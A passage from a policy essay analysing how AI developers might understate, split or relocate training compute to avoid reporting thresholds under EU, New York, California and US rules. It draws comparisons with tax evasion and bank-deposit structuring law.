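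The check is even weaker near the threshold. Honest estimates can be off by a factor of two, so a declared total between 0.5 and 1 × 10^25 could belong to a run above the EU threshold. If many developers declared totals just under the threshold, as firms cluster under size limits in other laws, the regulator would have reason to be suspicious but couldn't tell which of them had lied. It could ask everyone who declares more than half the threshold for outside records. That would catch some of the false reports, but it would also mean questioning companies that have done nothing wrong.

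A developer that cheats carefully can also make the two estimates agree, because both come from the developer itself. If it understates its utilisation, it can understate its token count by the same proportion. Some Ecuadorian firms seem to have done something similar, since 26 percent of filings declared lower costs than the firm's suppliers had reported. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that some firms understate both revenue and costs to look too small to audit.

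Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates cannot detect fraud, and that the authority or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware to do so. Detailed logs from every chip might be harder to fake, but a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and the logs would be unmanageable. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages instead, which are easier to submit but presumably also easier to fake. Chips that securely record their own work would solve much of this, but the technology is not ready and would need cooperation from governments and chip makers around the world. The regulator therefore needs information about the run from someone other than the developer.

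### Who else knows about a training run

The cloud provider knows the most, because it already records how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months, it was probably training a large model. Providers can also see how much data moves between the chips, which gives a better estimate of the size of a run than billing records do. But Erben and colleagues say both methods give only an upper limit. A developer could also spread a run over several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

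Governments could also require providers to identify their large customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Providers might have to check a customer's corporate structure, real owners and intended use of the chips. This would help more with undeclared runs than with false figures, because it would produce a list of companies that could be training large models. President Biden's 2023 order included a basic version that applied only to foreign customers of American providers.

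About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and it isn't clear that the AI Act lets the Commission demand provider records or customer checks. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud provider for records and submits them as proof. Companies with something to hide would not volunteer, but if most developers with compute totals just under the threshold supplied records, a refusal would be noticeable.

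This assumes that the cloud provider is a separate company from the developer. Some developers own their data centres, and others belong to the same group as their provider or have close ties to it. A record from a sister company is hardly a second source. These developers are in the same position as the self-employed Danes, and they include some of the companies most able to train very large models.

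Chip sellers remain independent of such a developer, and a government could require them to report large sales. They know how many chips the developer has, but this reveals little about any particular run. With 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example running at 40 percent utilisation, a developer could complete a 10^25-operation run in about three days. A regulator that knew about the chips would know that the company could have done this a hundred times in a year, but not whether it had. Chip sales are therefore more useful for finding companies than for checking the figures they report. The same is true of satellite images and of companies' own announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

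An electricity supplier can add some information about chip use, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones. Erben and colleagues suggest using energy consumption to estimate how many hours the hardware ran, which would give the regulator a third estimate to compare with the developer's two. The regulator would want the energy figure from the supplier, because a figure from the developer's own documentation isn't independent. A single meter may also cover a whole site where some chips train models and others answer queries, so the developer could attribute the power to whichever use suits it.

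### What American law allows providers to report

Most of the large cloud providers are American, so American law largely determines what they could be required to report. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that they report foreign customers' training runs for large models that could be useful in malicious cyber activity. A report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

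*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in a Harvard law journal, examines how far such a duty could go under the American constitution. Lu sees a problem with the word "capabilities". To report a model because of what it can do, the provider might have to look at the customer's data or the model itself, and the draft didn't explain how to judge a model's capabilities.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have deliberately built services that prevent them from seeing customers' work. All three offer encryption with keys that customers can keep themselves, and "confidential computing", which runs the work in a sealed part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot see into.

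Lu argues that forcing a provider to hand over this protected data could be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. If the provider has no reason of its own to monitor customers, a court might treat it as acting for the government. She also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would probably breach the First Amendment, because courts can treat computer code as speech and the government generally cannot compel speech.

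A duty to report simple measurements is much safer legally. Lu thinks requiring objective figures, such as the processing power used or the length of training, would probably be constitutional. Under the third-party doctrine in American law, people lose some privacy protection for information they have given to a business. She thinks this may well cover usage figures, though not encrypted content. This is a legal argument about draft rules, not a court ruling, so a judge could decide differently.

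If she is right, providers could report the number of chips and the hours, the two things a regulator most needs from them, but they could not be made to open the customer's files to see whether the chips were training a model, generating synthetic data or doing something else. The developer's claims about what the chips were for would therefore remain the hardest to check.

### Would a large developer lie?

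Many people who follow AI policy think this worry is overdone. One argument for that view has some force, but several of its premises are weaker than they look. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says it is "hard to imagine" a company that would spend hundreds of millions on a model and then "brazenly lie to the government about it".

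One factor is the cost of the run. Few companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and those that do are well known and have a lot to lose. But Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a run costs only about $7 million at the EU threshold and about $70 million at the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The price of compute also falls by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year. A high cost doesn't clearly favour honesty either, because a company that has spent more on a model loses more if an honest report leads to a refusal.

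Hundreds of people may know that a large run took place, which makes it very hard for a famous developer to pretend that it never happened. Far fewer know what the company told the government, so reporting a false figure does not require many people to cooperate. The American survey's answers were confidential, so an engineer who knew the real utilisation would have had no way to discover that the company had reported a lower figure.

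Transformer also assumes that a liar would have "a good chance" of eventually getting caught. This is plausible for a model that the company trains on rented chips and then releases to the public, but much less so for one that it trains in its own data centre and uses internally. Getting caught eventually may do the company little harm if it has already earned most of the money it expected from the model. Detection must also have consequences to deter lying. More than 80 percent of the Ecuadorian firms that heard from the tax authority about their missing revenue did nothing, and for most of them this seems to have been the right decision.

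The weakest premise may be that the company has to lie brazenly, because most of the methods in this section don't feel like lying. The company can pick the low end of a range for utilisation, decide that synthetic data doesn't count, or assign a month of chip time to research. Each choice has a justification, and the people making it may believe it.

So I expect Transformer to be right about the crudest case, in which a leading developer hides an entire run on rented chips. The argument is much less reassuring about a total of 1.3 × 10^25 that is reported as 0.95 × 10^25.

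### Employees as a second source

When a developer owns its data centre, people who used to work there may be the only outsiders with detailed knowledge of its compute. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels through which employees of developers and cloud providers can report violations, anonymously if they wish. The AI Act already applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues leave the enforcement authority to decide whether that is enough.

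Even if each employee is unlikely to speak up, the chance of detection can rise noticeably when many of them know about a hidden run. The small firm in the earlier example faced a 30 percent chance of detection and would have reported honestly at about 44 percent. If each person who knew had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the run, 23 such people would be enough to raise the chance of detection to that level. In practice their decisions are not independent. They work together, own shares in the same company and have probably all signed the same confidentiality agreement, so it is quite possible that none of them will speak up.

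What employees know matters as much as whether they are protected. Someone who ran the training cluster could tell a regulator about an undeclared run fairly easily, provided they knew that the law required a report. To expose a false figure, they would also need to have seen it. Requiring the engineers responsible for a run to sign the compute calculation would ensure that they see the figure, with little extra work, and would make it harder for a few people in the legal department to change it later.

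Governments could also pay for information, but a share of the fine would often be a weak incentive, because the fines themselves are often small compared with what employees stand to lose. A fifth of the EU's €15 million maximum for smaller firms would be €3 million, which might persuade an employee to report. A fifth of California's $1 million maximum would be $200,000, and a senior engineer at a successful AI company could easily own shares worth many times that.

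## Splitting workloads to stay below a threshold

A developer that splits a training run may be able to report only true figures, while one that understates a run has to report a false one. If a developer trains a model with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP in spring and uses another 0.8 × 10^25 to continue training it in autumn, it can truthfully describe two runs below the EU threshold of 10^25. Whether it has broken the law depends on whether the law requires it to add the two runs together.

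### What counts as splitting

Splitting is hard to define because it requires deciding what counts as one workload or one chip holding. For training, the most useful test is whether the work goes into the same model. Training periods that adjust the same weights belong to one workload, even if different companies supplied the chips. A company that trains two separate models side by side has two workloads.

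A developer that wants to use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP on a model but would rather not notify the European Commission has several ways to avoid giving notice, one of which is splitting the workload.

| What the developer does | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Uses less compute | Trains with 0.9 × 10^25 and stops | Lawful, and often what the rule is for |
| Picks a method that the rule leaves out | Spends 0.9 × 10^25 on a model that learns from a larger one | Lawful unless the rule changes |
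| Lies about the total | Uses 1.6 × 10^25 and declares 0.9 × 10^25 | Unlawful |
| Splits the run | Puts 0.8 × 10^25 into the same model twice and treats this as two runs | Unlawful if the rule adds the parts together |

A developer that splits a run gives up almost nothing, because all 1.6 × 10^25 operations still go into the model, whereas one that uses less compute ends up with a smaller run than it wanted. Splitting is also harder to catch than a lie in one respect, because an auditor can check a false compute figure against a cloud bill, but each half of a split run will pass that check. The auditor has to find out that the halves belong together.

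A developer that uses two cloud contracts for one model has a single workload, and the second contract only limits how much of it each provider can see. The case is less clear when one firm builds a model from another firm's weights. The final model contains the work of both firms, but if they didn't plan this together, neither has split a workload. The second firm may not even know how much compute the first one used.

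A training run that resumes a year later raises a similar question. The developer may have planned both halves from the start, or it may have released the model, raised more money and then decided to improve it. The weights and total compute are the same in both cases.

When affiliates (companies under common control) hold chips, there may be no model to examine yet. The natural test is who decides how to use the chips. If the same managers direct two sister companies, their chips are effectively one holding.

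### What banking law punishes

American law has addressed a similar problem in banking since 1986. Banks must report large cash transactions to the government, and *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates, gives the threshold as $10,000. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" that report.

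Dividing a bank deposit is a crime if the purpose is to keep the bank from reporting it. A shop owner who takes in $9,000 a day can legally deposit $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday. If she had $18,000 on Monday and made the same two deposits so that the bank would not report the money, she has committed an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

The offence of structuring deposits requires little beyond the purpose of evading a reporting requirement. The money can come from a lawful source, as Combs explains in *Structuring Transactions to Evade Reporting Requirements* (2026), and the depositor can use one bank or several. An attempt is enough, and anyone who helps is also guilty. The maximum prison sentence rises to ten years if the depositor was also breaking another federal law, or if the deposits were part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more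 than $100,000 in a year.

The ban on splitting cash deposits to avoid a report fits compute reporting quite well, because a large training run, like a large cash deposit, is lawful. A similar offence would let a government punish a developer for dividing a run to avoid a report, without treating the run itself as wrong. It would cover arrangements that the drafters of a counting rule didn't foresee, and it would apply to contractors who knowingly helped. A $1 million penalty means little to a large developer, but the threat of prison could deter the manager who signs the contracts that split the run.

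It is hard to prove that a developer split a workload to stay below a threshold, because developers also have ordinary reasons to divide hardware, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). The largest training runs already needed well over 100 megawatts of power in 2025, which is hard to find in one place, and OpenAI and Google had each trained a leading model across several data centres. The number of sites is therefore weak evidence of motive. A prosecutor would need planning documents or messages. A large run produces many of these, but they stay inside the company unless an employee discloses them or a court orders their release.

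A compute offence should apply only when a company divides work that it intends to put into one model. If it covered every attempt to stay below the threshold, it would punish companies for training smaller models, which the threshold was partly meant to encourage.

Honest companies also have a much stronger motive to look for a way around a compute threshold than honest depositors have to avoid a cash report. The bank fills in the cash report, which places very little burden on an honest customer. A developer has to file its own compute report, which can lead to burdensome duties or, under some proposals, a refusal.

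### How compute rules add up the parts

The EU and the American states mostly avoid the question of why a developer divided its work, because they define total compute to include the parts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. They don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later work on the model by the provider or on its behalf is part of the same model, even after release. If a provider resumes a training run a year later or splits it between two cloud contracts, all of the compute therefore counts toward the model's total. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring that total and notify the Commission if the model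 later crosses it.

The provider generally has to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it merges two models or starts from the weights of an existing one, it counts the compute that produced those weights. If it generates private training data, it also counts the compute for samples it discards, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 counts the compute for all 100. It does not count compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, or for failed data-generation experiments whose results it discards.

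New York's rule has a similar effect, since the amended text published by the New York State Senate counts later training together with the original run. California's law also counts initial training and later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Instead of counting all later work, a rule could count only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argue that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute, and that measuring every fine-tuned version would be very burdensome. The 1 percent estimate was reasonable in 2024, but the share has probably risen as developers have done more reinforcement learning. Their rule would also allow a developer to pre-train a model to just below the threshold, continue training it on general data, and call the additional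 training fine-tuning.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a compromise: later training should count once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, whether in one go or in instalments. They derive this figure from a scaling law, an observed relationship between compute and test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it hasn't seen:

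new loss ÷ old loss = (new compute ÷ old compute)^−0.15

Repeated runs of the same size vary by about 1 percent in loss, so an improvement must reach about 2 percent to be clearly real. Lowering the loss by 2 percent takes 14.4 percent more compute, or 15 percent after rounding up. A rule that counts added compute once it totals 15 percent would stop a developer from taking a model at 0.9 × 10^26 and adding three instalments of 6 percent each, because the instalments total 18 percent and bring the model to 1.06 × 10^26. The rule would also exempt most people who adapt existing models. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

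### When the parts belong to different companies

The European Commission uses a looser test when one company modifies another's model. The second company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. By the scaling law above, a third more compute lowers the loss by about 4 percent. If the original model already counted as posing systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the second company has to notify the Commission.

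If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a lower one, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 0.33 × 10^25. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 to modify the model before it becomes a provider, six times as much as a company that doesn't. Companies that modify models therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure.

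The one-third test leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unconnected company adds 0.25 × 10^25. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, but neither company has to notify the Commission. The second company doesn't become a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. If the first company had ordered the extra work, the total would count as its own. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative, so it could still decide otherwise in a particular case.

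New York's text leaves a different gap when two unconnected companies train the same model. If one uses 0.6 × 10^26 operations and the other then adds the same amount, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the definition, and neither company has used more than 10^26 operations. A court might count the original run toward the second company's total, since the definition of the model includes that compute, but the text can support either reading.

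New York counts affiliates only in its revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's when it applies the $500 million threshold. A large group therefore can't escape the heavier duties by moving its training into a subsidiary with no sales. Neither New York nor the EU uses chip holdings as a threshold. The 2024 American proposal had a threshold for clusters, but it probably would not have added up holdings at separate sites.

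Distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, is a larger omission. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. A developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, never sell it, and use it to produce a student with a counted total of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute used to generate private training data for the student counts, but it is much less than the compute used to train the teacher.

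The teacher model may still fall under the rules. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are "essential for providing a product or service". A regulator could argue that the teacher is essential to the student model that customers buy, although the company could reply that the phrase describes a model in daily use rather than one that helped train another.

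New York's original RAISE Act closed this gap by covering any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but the legislature dropped this provision when it aligned the law with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended version in March 2026. Pistillo and Villalobos had recommended a rule similar to the original provision, which would cover a student model whenever its teacher model is above the threshold.

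The table compares these rules with a possible offence modelled on bank structuring.

| Case | EU Act and guidelines | New York | Offence based on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cloud contracts for one model | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it, with proof of purpose |
| Run continued a year later | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it only if the developer planned the division |
| Model built on another firm's model | Covers it if the second firm adds more than a third | Unclear | Covers it only if someone arranged it to avoid a report |
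| Chips divided among affiliates | No chip threshold | No chip threshold; adds up revenue only | Covers it if the law requires reports of chip holdings |
| Student of an unreleased teacher | Leaves out the teacher's training compute | Leaves it out since the 2026 amendment | Probably doesn't cover it, because nobody divided a run |

Even where a rule covers a divided run, the developer is the one who adds up the compute. Each cloud provider sees only its own part, so Kryś and colleagues expect such runs to be hard to detect unless providers share information. New training methods also make it easier to train one model in several places because they need much less communication between sites. Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how often anyone will use these methods to avoid a rule, and the models trained over the internet by 2025 were weaker than others of similar size. In *Does Distributed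 Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates from a simulation that avoiding a proposed cluster registration rule would take about $31 million of hardware for a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion at the American threshold of 10^26, which would make registration a much stronger barrier at the American threshold.

### Does avoiding the threshold defeat itself?

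Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are hard to circumvent. A developer might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker, but if it uses less compute with the same methods, it gets a less capable and therefore less risky model. On this view, a company that stays below the threshold by using less compute has already done much of what the regulator wanted.

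The argument applies to using less compute, but not to splitting one model's training into several runs. A developer that trains a model with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then trains the same model with another 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, gets a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The argument applies to split runs only if they produce separate models, because two weaker models are not a substitute for one stronger one.

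How much a developer gives up by using less compute also depends on how far above the threshold it wanted to go. By the same scaling law, a company that cuts a planned run from 5 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 gets a loss about 27 percent higher. Cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 raises the loss by about 3 percent, only a little more than the smallest difference that Pistillo and Villalobos consider detectable. Loss doesn't translate neatly into what a model can do, but leading developers probably give up much more capability by staying below the threshold than developers who would have been just above it.

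Heim and Koessler's argument also assumes that the developer keeps the same methods. They reasonably count better algorithms as ordinary progress, but a developer that wants to stay below a threshold has an extra reason to look for methods that reduce counted compute, such as distillation. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones while using 60 percent less compute. At that rate, a distilled model using 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would match an ordinary one using 2.25 × 10^25.

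Savings from distillation may reach a factor of ten, but the evidence for savings that large is weaker. Some of it compares the sizes of the student and teacher without showing that they perform equally well. Other results come from reinforcement learning agents that learned from earlier agents, which differs considerably from training a large language model. The figures also leave out the compute used to train the teacher, and a company that trains a teacher and sells it in Europe has to report that model. Distillation therefore weakens a threshold most when the teacher stays private.

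Improving a model after pre-training can save even more training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Some require extra training, which the EU and New York now count toward their thresholds. Others let the finished model use more compute on each question, and no regime imposes duties based on that compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100 if the model uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than would otherwise be efficient. This makes little sense for a company that answers millions of cheap questions a day. It could make sense for someone who badly wants good answers to only a few questions, which may include some of the people regulators worry about most.

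How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If it exists to pick out the most advanced models of the day, Heim and Koessler are mostly right, because a rival with the same methods and five times the compute will still be ahead. If it exists to catch models above a fixed level of danger, their argument is much weaker. If better algorithms keep doubling the value of compute every nine months, then in two years a developer that stays at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP will be able to train a model that would take about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods.

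## Moving training or chips to another jurisdiction

A developer that moves training or chips to another country can put the evidence there too, and sometimes escapes the legal duty to report. If it only splits a run, it stays within the regulator's reach, and the regulator only has to find the parts and add them up. How much a developer escapes by moving depends on what it moves and on whether the law applies because of where the training happens, where customers use the model, which country's chips are used, or where the company has its headquarters.

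### Four moves and the laws that still apply

The developer can train in its own data centre abroad and sell the model at home, or keep its staff at home and rent chips abroad over the internet. It can also move the company or stop selling the model in the regulated market.

A rule that applies only to training inside a country's borders is the easiest to escape, because a developer can train on chips it owns or rents abroad. Such a rule would also miss any model that a company trained abroad for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper power, and then sold at home.

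The EU AI Act avoids this problem by applying to sales. Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they do so. A French developer that trains in Texas and moves its headquarters to Singapore must still give the Commission the same notice, as long as it sells in Europe.

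New York's test is broader. According to Legal 500, the RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, regardless of where the developer is headquartered. If engineers in Manhattan train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the model is arguably "developed" partly in New York, even if nobody in the state uses it. The EU has no clear equivalent rule for models that a company trains in Europe and sells only elsewhere.

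According to a guide on Mondaq, American chip controls apply to the hardware itself, so a foreign data centre can break American law by knowingly buying chips that someone else exported without a licence. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

| Move | Rule on the place of training | EU AI Act | New York RAISE Act | US chip controls |
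|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train abroad, sell at home | No longer applies | Still applies | Still applies | Apply to American chips abroad |
| Rent foreign chips remotely | No longer applies | Still applies if the model is on the EU market | Still applies if the model has a link to the state | Depend on the customer's headquarters and the amount of compute |
| Move the company | Still applies if training stays | Still applies | Still applies if the model has a link to the state | May become stricter |
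| Withdraw the product | Still applies if training stays | Generally stops applying | Still applies if development stays | Still apply |

Training abroad can still help a company hide a run from the European Commission, because the Commission will find it harder to get records from a foreign data centre. In the earlier example in euros, not reporting the run cost the small firm €69.5 million on average. If training abroad halved the chance of detection, that cost would fall to about €37 million, so the firm would pay up to €32 million extra to train there. The large firm would hide its run only if moving cut the chance of detection below about 6 percent, which is hard to imagine for a model it sells openly in Europe.

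### What happened when tax havens agreed to share information

Tax evaders use foreign banks in much the same way. A French resident owes French tax on interest from a Swiss account, so moving money to Switzerland changes what the tax office can see but not what she owes.

Until 2009 most tax havens refused to sign treaties to share bank information. That April the G20 threatened sanctions against havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied where the money went. They used confidential quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on how much residents of each country held in banks in each of 13 havens between the end of 2003 and mid-2011.

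Johannesen and Zucman compared how deposits changed after a treaty between two countries, such as France and Switzerland, with how they changed between pairs of countries that had no treaty. The method allowed for fixed differences between pairs and for shocks that affected everyone, such as the financial crisis. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. Some deposits belong to companies with nothing to fear from a treaty, so they assumed that tax evaders own about half and concluded that evaders withdrew roughly 22 percent of their money.

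Most tax evaders left their money where it was, perhaps because the treaties were weak. A tax office could request information only about a named person, and it needed well-documented grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

The money that left mostly went to other havens. Each additional treaty that France signed raised French deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven that had no treaty with France, but did not raise them in havens that had one. Cyprus signed two compliant treaties and its deposits grew by 60 percent, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15 percent. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

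Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax, did not respond to the treaties, so a general decline in the more cooperative havens probably doesn't explain the results. The evidence for shifting is weaker than for the 11 percent fall. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for separate yearly changes in every country and every haven, they still found a modest fall but could no longer detect the shifting.

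The 12-treaty minimum also counted treaties that havens signed with each other. These made up almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009, and they did not help countries trying to collect tax. A compute agreement that counted signatures would encourage the same behavior, so it would be better to measure how much of the world's AI hardware the signatories cover.

The EU's Savings Directive was already in place and did not depend on suspicion. Under it, banks in 18 havens helped EU countries tax the interest they paid to EU residents. A Jersey bank, for example, withheld 35 percent of the interest as tax and passed most of that tax on without naming the customer. By Johannesen and Zucman's simplest estimate, deposits from EU residents fell by about 19 percent in havens that applied the directive. The money that moved because of the treaties went only to havens that did not apply the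 directive. Some of the deposits that seemed to leave may have stayed in the same havens under the names of shell companies, whose accounts the directive did not cover.

Johannesen and Zucman conclude that one agreement covering many countries at once would work better than a series of treaties. Since 2017, more than 100 jurisdictions have begun exchanging account information automatically under a common OECD standard, although the United States has not joined. If the earlier pattern holds, the people who most want secrecy will move their money to places outside the standard, but they will have fewer places to choose from.

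A developer that rents compute can move its next run to another provider when its contract ends, about as easily as a saver can move a bank deposit, while a company that owns a data centre cannot move it. An agreement on compute reporting that covered only some countries would therefore mainly push developers that rent to providers in the other countries. A government that could ask foreign providers only about runs it already suspected would learn as little as the American tax office did.

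### Chinese developers in foreign data centres

Export controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to rent compute abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China and to companies headquartered there, but those companies could still remotely use the same chips in other countries.

The clearest case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article that relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, puts the contract at up to $100 million and says the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer. It also repeats allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centres in South-East Asia. ServerNews'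 *Безоблачно*, which draws on the trade press, reports that ByteDance also rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle, and that other Chinese firms had used Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms since at least 2023.

These are press accounts, most of them second-hand. They show that large AI companies move their computing across borders, but they concern a ban on buying chips, not a duty to report a training run.

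### The American response

In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule that it says is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

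Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). INF Tech's Indonesian cluster uses chips newer than the H100, and it would have about three times the permitted capacity even if they were no faster.

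A limit on computing capacity does not cap the size of a training run, because a customer can train for longer. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A customer could therefore stay under the American limit and still train a model that counts as a systemic risk in Europe.

A customer could train faster by renting from several data centres. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. But if the customer connects two sites that belong to different operators, it may be the only party that knows about the link.

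Data centres that keep their customers secret will find it harder to get chips. An exporter has to obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, the exporter will be presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reads the provision a little less strictly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Under both readings, the data centre has a reason to disclose. It is difficult to give developers a similar reason, but BIS can do it here because the data centre wants chips from its supplier.

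The rule also covers a data centre that already has its chips and later starts serving a restricted customer. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. It is less clear what happens when a Chinese company rents chips inside the United States, since nothing leaves the country. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS did not treat cloud services as exports. The Act would address this more directly by letting BIS license remote access itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by late November, when Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) still described it as House-passed.

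In December, two other bills were closer to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act into the final defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The White House added provisions to the act against remote use of chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

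To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported chips are, such as inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself. The chip industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could meet the requirement, but the only evidence is the sponsor's account. Nvidia has since said it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits.

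*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a reader without legal training, sensibly points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knows when the inspector is coming can move the chips back in time. Location tracking also doesn't address remote use. INF Tech's chips could stay in Indonesia, where their paperwork put them, while training a model for Shanghai. For compute reporting, location data would mainly be useful as an independent count of the chips a developer holds abroad.

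Location data doesn't show who is using the chips, but cloud providers know and could report it. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). But reporting would be voluntary, and a provider has little reason to report a $100 million customer it wants to keep.

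Host countries now also face some pressure, as tax havens did. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If other host countries follow, developers will have fewer places to train that lack such disclosure rules.

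### Does reporting drive developers away?

Despite a common objection to compute reporting, developers are unlikely to move abroad to avoid a report that has no further consequences, because other costs matter much more. Suppose a run uses 100 megawatts for 60 days. If electricity is $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper in another country, training there saves about $2.9 million, which would cover the cost of many reports. Developers have good reasons to train wherever they can find cheap power and enough chips, so a run abroad is weak evidence that a company is avoiding a report.

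Some developers have too much capital invested in their clusters to move easily. At roughly $43,000 per chip, the price in the INF Tech deal, a new cluster of 100,000 chips abroad would cost over $4 billion. Developers that rent compute would lose much less by moving.

The objection becomes stronger if the report can lead to a refusal, and it then matters a great deal what brings a training run under the law. If the government can refuse any training run inside its borders, reporting would cost the small firm in the earlier example €100 million on average. Renting chips abroad would remove that risk completely, so the firm would gain on average by moving if it could do so for less than €100 million.

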